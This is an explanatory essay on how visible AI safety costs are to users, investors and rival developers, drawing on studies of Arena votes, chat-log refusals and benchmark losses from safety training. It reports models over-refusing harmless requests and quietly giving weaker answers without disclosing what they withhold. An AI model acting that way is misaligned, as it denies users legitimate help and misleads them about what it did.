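# How visible different AI safety costs are to users, investors and rival developers

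## What safety costs are and who can see them

A *safety cost* is anything a developer gives up to make an AI model safer: performance, answered requests, time, computing power, staff or money. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, test them before release, filter what users type, and employ researchers to study how models fail. This work uses resources that could have gone into a more capable product, and some of it makes the product less helpful.

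Outsiders notice some safety costs within seconds and learn of others only when an insider talks. The difference matters because AI developers compete for customers and capital. A customer who runs into a safety cost may move to a competitor. A cost that outsiders can't see won't drive customers away, but outsiders also won't object if the company drops the safety measure behind it.

### The alignment tax

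Researchers usually call the total of these costs the *alignment tax*, meaning the extra cost of building a system safely compared with building the same system without the safety work. Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post by Jan Leike, gives a useful breakdown. It was in circulation by January 2023, when Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI.

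A performance tax is a loss of ability. If the model without alignment training reaches score Z on some task and the aligned model reaches only Z′, there is a performance tax on that task. Leike prefers to express it as the extra computing power that the aligned model needs at answer time to get back to Z. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one carries a tax of 100%. (Leike puts a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks at 40%; counting only the additional answers, as in the first example, gives 30%.)

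A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, chips and payment for the people who rate answers. For InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI built from GPT-3, Leike guessed roughly 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between finishing a raw model and having one aligned well enough to release. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and about three months once it could reuse data and code. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar split, grading safety proposals on performance, cost and date.

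Machine-learning papers often use the term "alignment tax" more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a fall from 80 to 78 is a tax of two points. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the data or computing power needed to bring a model's violation rate below a target from the capability lost in the process, and uses the term only for the lost capability. Both definitions cover only the part of the cost that a benchmark can measure. If a company halved its safety staff without changing its models' scores, its alignment tax would stay the same under either definition, so the wider sense is better for asking what outsiders can see.

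In a working AI company the tax takes six concrete forms:

- lower scores on benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models;
- refusals, meaning replies in which the model declines the request, which cost most when they are false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or diverts);
- delay, when a model waits for further testing or training;
- computing power for safety research and testing;
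- computing power for running safeguards, such as a safeguard classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or answers and triggers either a block or a fallback to a less capable model;
- staff who work on safety and not on the product.

Leike counts the refusal of legitimate requests as a performance tax, although standard benchmarks capture it poorly. *Safety compute* is the computing power used for safety research, testing and monitoring. Management sets the research share and can change it at will, whereas the computing power needed to run safeguards grows with every request. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) also count lost revenue from products that a company declines to build, and the lost advantage of being first to market. They concede that this advantage may be weak, since latecomers can copy the leader's research.

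### What each audience can observe

*Visibility* means how easily a given outsider can notice a safety cost, and how soon. It depends on who is looking.

Users can see their own chats, the price they pay and how fast the model answers. They notice a refusal immediately and can try the same request on a competing model. They can't see how a company divides its computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that initially gives an assumed 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Any increase for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers keeps new models on schedule but gives people less service in the meantime, while taking it from capability research delays better models. Users may therefore feel the effect of safety compute, perhaps as a usage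 limit or a long wait for the next model, without knowing the cause. A company that moved chips from safety research to serving customers would appear to its users to have improved the product.

Investors can draw on company filings, revenue figures and the news. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company files a prospectus (Form S-1) with the securities regulator. The prospectus describes the company's risks and spending but need not list safety research separately. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its computing power in a filing that Gan quotes as "a single, fungible pool", which it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI is the only leading developer to have directly disclosed its total computing capacity over time, measured in electrical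 power, but those figures don't show the share used for safety.

Rival developers are better placed to see safety costs. They can run thousands of test prompts through a competitor's public model, watch its hiring and recruit its former employees. They can also read its papers and its system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Job advertisements can be specific. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that OpenAI was looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page has a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings. But advertisements are a poor guide to headcount, because one listing can yield ten hires or none. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research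 of all kinds made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, and warned that a team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet.

Outside estimates of the safety share are therefore imprecise. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the staffing figures a "rough estimate". *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* instead used a language model to sort the titles of each company's publications into safety, capabilities and other. The post cautions against comparing Google DeepMind with the other companies, because papers in an index are not equivalent to blog posts on a company's front page. Titles also don't show how companies use their chips, and Gan points out that safety research is hard to tell from capability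 research even for someone who can see how a company uses its computing power.

Rivals can also see little of the models that a competitor has not yet released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two profit-maximising companies that may slow down so that safety work can catch up. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when each company sees the other's progress only after a lag, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before the other reacts. A developer that holds back internally therefore gives its rival little reason to do the same, because the rival cannot observe the restraint.

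### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, whose quality a buyer can check before buying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use. After a car repair, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. A single product can also have qualities of all three kinds, as an AI model does.

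A benchmark score is a search quality. The developer publishes it, and a buyer can look it up before paying.

False-positive refusals are an experience quality, because users mostly discover them while working. Learning by use is slow and incomplete. In an experiment in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), people decided whether to rely on AI systems whose quality they could not see. Their decisions improved over time, but they still used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Partial disclosure helped them avoid the bad systems.

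Computing power for safety research is a credence quality. A customer who has used a model for a year without a serious failure cannot tell whether thorough research prevented one or whether none was ever likely. A developer can also turn an experience quality into a credence quality by concealing it. Claude Fable 5's safeguards were initially hidden, so a user who got a weaker answer without notice could not tell that a safeguard had caused it.

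Sellers of credence goods have an incentive to skimp. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, show that the market can keep sellers honest under certain conditions. One is that either the buyer can verify what work the seller did or the law holds the seller liable for inadequate work. A car owner can partly verify a repair by asking the mechanic to leave the old part in the trunk. An AI company's customer has no comparable check short of an audit. Askell and colleagues argue that buyers who cannot assess an AI system's risk cannot adjust what they pay for it, which gives companies a reason to underinvest in safety.

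Better information would not entirely remove the incentive to underinvest in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. The firms know how much safety training the provider has done before they negotiate the fee. The provider may still do too little, because the fee captures only part of the training's value to the firms. The result concerns everyday errors such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, not catastrophic risks.

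### From a visible cost to a penalty

A safety cost can be visible to outsiders without hurting the developer. Its effect depends on whether outsiders see the cost, whether they trace it to safety work rather than some other cause (*attribution*), and whether they act on it. Attribution can be difficult because a slow answer, for example, may come from a safeguard classifier or from a crowded data centre. The *competitive penalty* is the loss of users, investment or market position that follows when outsiders notice a cost.

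An early case shows how hard the second and third questions can be to answer. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, while Midjourney and Stable Diffusion launched with fewer restrictions and reached more users. Leike offers this as an example of a performance tax in a competitive market, but adds that the link between restrictions and reach is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

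The three questions translate into a simple product:

expected penalty = chance that outsiders notice × chance that they attribute it to safety × loss if both happen

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer tightens its safeguards and its model starts to refuse harmless chemistry questions. Over a year, there is a 90% chance that customers notice and, if they do, an 80% chance that they blame safety measures. If both happen, the developer loses $50 million in cancelled subscriptions. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 × $50 million, or $36 million.

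The same developer also halves the computing power of its safety researchers. There is a 10% chance that anyone outside notices within the year. If they do, there is a 50% chance that they recognise it as a cut to safety rather than a routine reshuffle. If both happen, the developer loses $200 million because large customers react badly. The expected penalty is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $10 million. The potential loss is four times that from the refusals, but it would have to reach $720 million for the expected penalties to be equal. If a departing researcher publishes the figures and the chance of notice rises to 90%, the expected penalty rises to $90 million.

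The refusals bring the developer a penalty for taking a safety measure, while the computing cut brings a reward for abandoning one. With these numbers, both results push the developer towards fewer refusals and a smaller research budget.

The formula is a way to keep track of the costs, not an empirical law. The chances in it are guesses, and they differ between a student with a free account and a bank. The loss can be negative when a customer prefers the more cautious supplier. The formula also leaves out people who abandon a slow or unhelpful model without asking why, though the developer still loses revenue from them.

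The claim to test is that benchmark scores, refusals and delays are public, while research computing power and headcount are hidden and therefore easier to cut. Evidence against it would include visible costs that users don't mind, or research cuts that outsiders quickly discover and punish. Developers can also change what is visible through announcements. When OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power for alignment research, it gave outsiders a figure to hold it to.

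## Refusals in public chat logs and Chatbot Arena

Users notice a refusal at once and can often trace it to safety, because the reply usually gives a reason. It is harder to establish how they then respond. Researchers have studied this using votes on a public ranking site, logs of real chats and experiments with paid participants. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) found that safety training still often makes models refuse harmless prompts.

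### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a website where users compare language models. A user types a prompt, receives replies from two randomly chosen, anonymous models, and votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The site then reveals which models wrote the replies (Caoui 2025, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*). *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founding paper, reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users in the site's first nine months, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. The site pairs models of similar strength more often because it takes more votes to determine which is better.

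Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

The published scores are the ones that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal scores should each win half of their contests against each other, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64%.

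Voters don't have to give a reason, so a refusal that loses a vote counts the same as a wrong or badly written answer, even if the model was right to refuse. A refusal hurts a model's ranking only when the voter prefers the opponent's reply. If both models refuse the same request, the voter will probably choose a tie, and neither model will drop in the ranking. Developers care enough about their ranking to have tested private variants of their models on the site before release.

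### The refusal penalty in votes

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) examines how refusals fare in Chatbot Arena contests. Pasch started from 57,477 Arena conversations and kept the 49,938 with only one user prompt, so that each vote applied to a single pair of replies.

Pasch then sorted almost 100,000 replies by whether the model refused and why. He searched for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and labelled 3,500 replies by hand. An *ethical refusal* declines on grounds of safety, law or propriety, for example when the user asks how to hack a computer. A *technical refusal* declines because the model lacks the information or the ability, for example when the user asks for the current gold price. Pasch counted replies that gave both reasons as ethical refusals, and replies that voiced a concern but still attempted the task as disclaimers. A small language model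 trained on these labels then classified the full set. It matched the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing.

| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Tied | Lost | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 31% | 33% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 28% | 34% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 31% | 39% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 39% | 46% | 13% |
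| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 41% | 51% | 4% |

The win rate falls from 36% for normal replies to 8% for ethical refusals. Technical refusals win about twice as often as ethical ones, although neither gives the user an answer. This suggests that voters penalize a model less when it seems unable to help than when it seems unwilling.

The effect on a model's rank depends on how often it refuses. If a tie counts as half a win, normal replies in Pasch's data score 51.5% and ethical refusals 28.5%, a gap of 23 percentage points. If a model that would otherwise be level with its opponents refuses 3% of prompts on ethical grounds, its expected score falls by 0.03 × 23, or about 0.7 percentage points, to 49.3%. By the formula above, that is a deficit of about 5 Arena points. A model that refused 20% of prompts would fall about 32 points behind. Five points can change the order of models with similar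 scores, but won't put a clearly better model below a weaker one.

These figures don't show that refusing caused the whole loss. The prompts that models refuse differ from the ones they answer, and the people who write them may differ too. In Pasch's regression, the win rate is 37 percentage points lower for ethical refusals after controlling for which models competed and the length of the replies, but the regression doesn't control for the subject of the prompt. The head-to-head figure of 4% is better evidence because both replies respond to the same request. But the two models also differ in other ways, and the one that refused might have written the weaker answer if it had answered.

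Voters are a little more lenient toward refusals when the request is plainly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for harmful content, flagged 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Refusals won 11% of the votes on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest, which included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The win rate reached 17% for hate speech, where refusals still lost 44% of the time. *EvalTree* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Arena votes where the moderation tool flagged one of the two replies as toxic. Voters preferred the toxic reply in 51% of cases and the other reply, often a refusal, in 28%.

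Arena also makes a refusal look worse than it would in ordinary use, because the voter sees it beside another model's attempt at the same task and can vote for that model instead. Someone using a single chatbot has to try another product to find out whether a rival would have answered.

### What users do after a refusal

A vote records a user's preference but not what the user does next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether people stop chatting after a refusal, using a natural experiment, in which chance rather than a researcher assigns people to conditions. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one chat and answer a near-identical prompt in another. If chance alone determines which users get a refusal, any difference in what users do next is the effect of the refusal.

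Kireyev took conversations from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the demonstration site that also hosted Arena, and WildChat from a website that gave free access to OpenAI's models. The analysis runs separately for each model in each collection:

1. A language model labels the first reply in each conversation as a refusal or an answer.
2. Software converts the user's opening message into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and adds a score for how risky the moderation tool judges it to be. Only prompts with at least a slight risk score stay in, because refusals cluster there.
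3. A statistical model uses these numbers to estimate how likely each prompt was to meet a refusal, and how likely its user was to continue after a refusal or after an answer. This makes it possible to compare refused conversations with answered ones that began in much the same way. As a check, Kireyev also pairs near-duplicate prompts directly.
4. The outcome is whether the user sends another message after the first reply.

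Ten conversations in the WildChat data contain the same request to GPT-4 Turbo for an episode synopsis in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and answered once. In the refused conversation that Kireyev traces, the user left. The statistical model estimated a 29% chance that this user would have continued if GPT-4 Turbo had answered.

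The data cover 15 models and yield 19 estimates, because four models appear in two sets of conversations. Thirteen estimates, covering 11 of the models, met Kireyev's standard of precision. Most of the other six rest on too few refusals. Llama-2-13b-chat instead gave too few answers for comparison because it refused 68% of the risky prompts, which suggests that very cautious models are among the hardest to assess by this method.

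| Model | Conversations | Change in the chance of another message (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky sample | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov. 2023) | WildChat, risky sample | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Jan. 2024) | WildChat, risky sample | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general sample | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
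| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky sample | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky sample | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general sample | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky sample | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
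| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky sample | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven estimates show a statistically significant loss, from 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six are indistinguishable from zero.

The GPT-4o estimate for general traffic amounts to 76 lost conversations per 1,000 refusals, with a plausible range of 27 to 126. Kireyev's error analysis implies that about 181 of those 1,000 users would have written again if the model had answered, compared with about 105 after a refusal. Most of the users would have left after one reply anyway, but the refusals drove away roughly two-fifths of those who would have stayed.

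The null results mean different things. For GPT-4o mini in the risky sample, the interval is wide enough to include a loss of 11 points. For GPT-4.1 mini the interval is very narrow, but the same calculation implies that only 1 or 2% of the refused users would have continued after an answer, so refusals could have driven away very few of them. The positive figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo reflects users' persistence more than their satisfaction. In that sample, 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. Across all 13 estimates, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying.

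Adjusting for prompt content greatly changes the result for some models. With Koala-13b, users who received a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue in the raw data, but only 3 points less likely when Kireyev compared similar prompts. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever reply they get. The same bias may inflate the raw gap in Pasch's votes, though the adjustment made far less difference for the older GPT-4 models.

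Some feature of a prompt that the numbers don't capture, such as a subtle jailbreak attempt (a prompt designed to get around the safeguards), could still affect both whether the model refuses and whether the user persists. The labels are another source of error. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with a different classifier, the GPT-4o loss on general traffic shrank to 5.4 points and the Vicuna-13b loss was no longer significant. The other significant losses remained significant.

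Losing a conversation also matters much less than losing a customer. Both websites were free, so nobody had a subscription to cancel, and many users tried again. In the three largest WildChat samples, 77 to 84% of the matched pairs came from the same internet address, often because someone had resubmitted a prompt in a new chat. The method then counts the first chat as abandoned even though the person is still using the product. The two GPT-4 Turbo losses remained when Kireyev compared only different users in those samples.

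*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same two collections, suggests that refusals matter less. It found that they made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before negative feedback than before other messages. Users who complained were mostly unhappy with an answer they had received. The two results are compatible because a user who leaves without replying gives no feedback.

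### How the wording changes the reaction

Two replies can withhold the same dangerous detail and leave the user with quite different impressions. In Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people in the United States each rated eight replies, 3,840 in all. The requests were neutral in themselves, such as a question about common methods of preventing network intrusions. Participants played either someone with a harmless motive, here an IT specialist protecting a company, or someone with a harmful one, a hacker who wanted to get past the defences. They then saw a reply in one of five styles:

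- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a refusal that offered related information instead;
- partial compliance, which discusses the topic in general terms, leaves out anything specific enough to act on, and never mentions that it is doing so;
- a full answer.

Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with a reason or an alternative fell in between. Ratings depended most on whether the reply matched participants' expectations, and the motive they had to imagine made almost no difference.

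The size of the penalty therefore depends partly on presentation, even when the safety measure protects the same information. Wording can't explain the whole gap between partial compliance and a flat refusal, because partial compliance gives the user something. But giving a reason for the refusal also softened the reaction, even though it adds no help with the task. Longer ethical refusals also won more often in the votes Pasch analyzed. In Kireyev's data, the penalty for refusals by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo was 16.6 points for short ones and 9.6 for long ones, although the margins of error overlap.

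Partial compliance also makes the safety cost less visible, as Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards did, so a developer can reduce the penalty by being less open about what it withholds. Users minded partial compliance less than other styles of refusal, but few of the nine models Zheng and colleagues tested used it, and the scoring models that developers use in training often ranked it last.

These ratings come from role-playing participants who read pre-written replies. They measure how participants felt after one exchange, not whether anyone later switched products.

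A more recent experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), showed 599 people a series of 18 replies generated with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some replies were correct, some contained false statements, and some declined to answer. Explaining the refusals made people more satisfied with them when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. Participants preferred even false answers to refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. They also did not see answers from a model that sometimes refused as more accurate than answers from one that never did. The refusals cited missing or conflicting information rather than safety, so they resemble Pasch's technical refusals. The Arena votes suggest that ethical refusals are less popular than technical ones, so the experiment may understate how much users dislike refusals made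 for safety.

### From lost chats to market share

None of these studies follows paying customers from one product to another, but the available numbers suggest that the average effect on a developer's traffic is small. In Kireyev's general sample for GPT-4o, the model refused a prompt with some risk score in 540 of 14,848 conversations. A loss of 7.6 percentage points on those refusals comes to about 41 conversations, or fewer than 3 in every 1,000. Kireyev also cites research on a banking chatbot in which a single failed exchange preceded about 45% of long-term departures. If such failures cause customers to leave, rare refusals would matter more than their number implies, but the research doesn't show that they do.

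An average can hide losses concentrated among a few customers. A security analyst or a toxicologist may meet more refusals in a morning than most people do in a year, and such customers have the most reason to switch. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to model this switching. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but still had larger estimated market shares because their answers were better. Their strictness let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. If every developer had to follow the same refusal policy, the proprietary models could gain share. In this model, a developer that refuses loses one segment of demand but keeps its overall lead. The shares are estimated from votes, however, not sales figures.

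How much a refusal hurts a developer depends on how people choose a product. Caoui considers users who pick the best model for each prompt and users who commit to one company for everything. When a user chooses prompt by prompt, a refusal loses the developer only that prompt. A committed user weighs occasional refusals against everything else the product does well, so a developer with a strong model can keep that user despite quite a few refusals. Caoui estimates that better model intelligence accounted for 61% of the rise in value to the average user between July 2024 and July 2025, with the rest coming from tone, formatting and similar features. A developer whose model is clearly ahead can probably refuse more requests without losing users than one with several close rivals can.

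Rivals and researchers can measure refusals without waiting for users to complain. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically asks models to repeat encyclopedia text on 421 topics and records what they refuse. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, in line with OpenAI's stated policy, and the system also detected changes that no company had announced. The drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is consistent with developers fearing a penalty for refusals, but better-targeted safeguards or political pressure would also produce it.

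Users voted against ethical refusals more than technical ones, although Pasch had considered that they might prefer ethical refusals as a sign of responsibility. Votes were more lenient for hate speech and illegal requests, but even there refusals lost far more often than they won. Consumers do say they would pay for some kinds of protection. In a choice experiment by Zou (2026), *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, the most valuable feature was keeping human staff out of users' conversations, at $11.20 a month. That feature protects users without making the answer less useful, whereas a refusal mostly protects other people and denies the user the help they asked for.

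The argument is stronger for business buyers. An offensive reply from a bank's website chatbot embarrasses the bank, while a refusal inconveniences the person using it. Arena votes and chat logs reflect only users' reactions, so they would miss a buyer's preference for caution. But there is little direct evidence that such buyers seek out models that refuse more. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that the web versions of major chatbots moderate content more strictly than the programming interfaces that businesses use to connect to the same companies' models. If business customers wanted the strictest model available, one might expect the reverse. They may instead prefer to start with a permissive model and add their own filters.

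## Benchmark scores before and after safety training

The tax on a benchmark is a model's score before safety training minus its score afterwards. Anyone can look up a model's benchmark score, but the tax is harder to find because developers usually publish only one of the two scores. Anyone who wants to calculate it needs the model as it was before safety training.

### InstructGPT's lower scores

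*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, in which OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to write answers that the second model rated highly. The training covered more than safety, because OpenAI wanted the model to follow instructions as well as be truthful and harmless.

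The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But scores fell on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage of text), HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a text) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and warned that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption".

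OpenAI recovered much of the lost benchmark performance by mixing text like GPT-3's original training data into the human feedback stage. The losses shrank on every test, and the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. A simpler remedy, penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores and lowered the reward model's ratings of the answers.

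This loss was public because OpenAI had both models and chose to publish the comparison. It probably mattered little to customers. About 18% of their use was classification and question answering, while about 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. A customer who wanted help with a product description got a better model, regardless of its SQuAD score.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

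The losses can be much larger in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured them with a simplified version of the process that the Chinese company DeepSeek described for its R1 model:

1. *Reasoning training.* Huang and colleagues skipped this stage by downloading three public models that had already been through it: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. All three started from the same Qwen model.
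2. *Safety training.* They trained each model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times.

The second stage used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every question with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning before each answer.

To measure harmfulness, Huang and colleagues asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers. They measured reasoning with AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The table shows the results for s1.1-32B as percentages.

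| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it was built from. The training took ten minutes on eight chips. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

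Huang and colleagues tested the other two models' reasoning only on GPQA. Training with DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points and reduced the share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 29.5% to 1.2% for LIMO. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, but 42.1% of its answers were still harmful. LIMO lost 8 points with SafeChain, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, to 30.5%.

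These figures show that the tax can be large, but they are a poor guide to what commercial developers lose. The safety data contained only harmful questions, with no ordinary mathematics or science to help the model retain its skills. Some of the differences are also small. The drop on AIME24 after training on SafeChain, for example, is three problems. The SafeChain paper had reported improvements in some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues did not find them.

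### Two ways to reduce the loss

The DeepSeek model may have lost so little with SafeChain because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. Huang and colleagues suggested that training on familiar text does less damage. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a method on this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before safety training, which is otherwise unchanged, they have the model rewrite the reasoning and answer of each example in its own words. They keep the original text if a filter finds that the rewrite is too long or comments on the instructions.

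They tried it with three safety datasets on s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the table above. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

| Safety dataset | Accuracy, original examples | Accuracy, rewritten examples | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
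| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal dataset cut the drop in benchmark scores from 39 points to 9, with a small loss of safety. Rewriting STAR-1 cut the drop only from 17 points to 14. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to explain much of the drop for some datasets but little for others.

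*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the training procedure instead. The method, also called SAVeR², rewards the model for checking whether a request is harmful, keeping its reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering useful advice when it refuses. It also trains the model on mathematics, coding and general questions at the same time.

Each training step shifts the model's internal numbers in some direction. Let *s* be the direction from the safety examples and *r* the direction from the reasoning examples. If *s* · *r* is negative, the safety step would make reasoning worse, and SAVeR² replaces *s* with

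*s*′ = *s* − ((*s* · *r*) / |*r*|²) *r*

This removes the part of the safety step that works against reasoning. For example, if *s* is (1, −1) and *r* is (0, 1), *s*′ is (1, 0). The protection is exact only for very small steps, so reasoning can still get somewhat worse over a long training run.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Safety score before | Safety score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
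| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

Two of the three models scored slightly higher on average after safety training. Sun and colleagues also trained the full-size DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while its score for safe reasoning and answers rose from 47.1 to 78.4.

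Safety training now barely lowers scores on these tests. But the 7B model in the table refused 48% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, up from 5% before safety training. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%. Reasoning tests don't include such prompts, so a model can keep its score while refusing many more of its users' harmless requests.

### Who has the model from before safety training

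Huang, Xie and Sun and their colleagues could all calculate how much safety training changed a model's benchmark scores because they did the training themselves. They downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that define it), tested the model, trained it and tested it again.

If a developer releases only the finished model, outsiders can't compare its scores before and after safety training, even if the weights are open. The developer may not be able to isolate the effect of safety training either. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a final stage that made the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. Comparing scores before and after that stage would mix any loss from safety training with the gain from further reasoning training. To separate them, DeepSeek would have to train a second version without the safety part.

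For a closed model, which runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders see only the score after safety training. Suppose that a new model scores 88 on some test and comes third. It might have scored 91 and come first without safety training, or it might have scored 88 anyway because its training data were weaker. Outsiders can see that it came third, but it is almost impossible for them to tell whether safety training was the reason.

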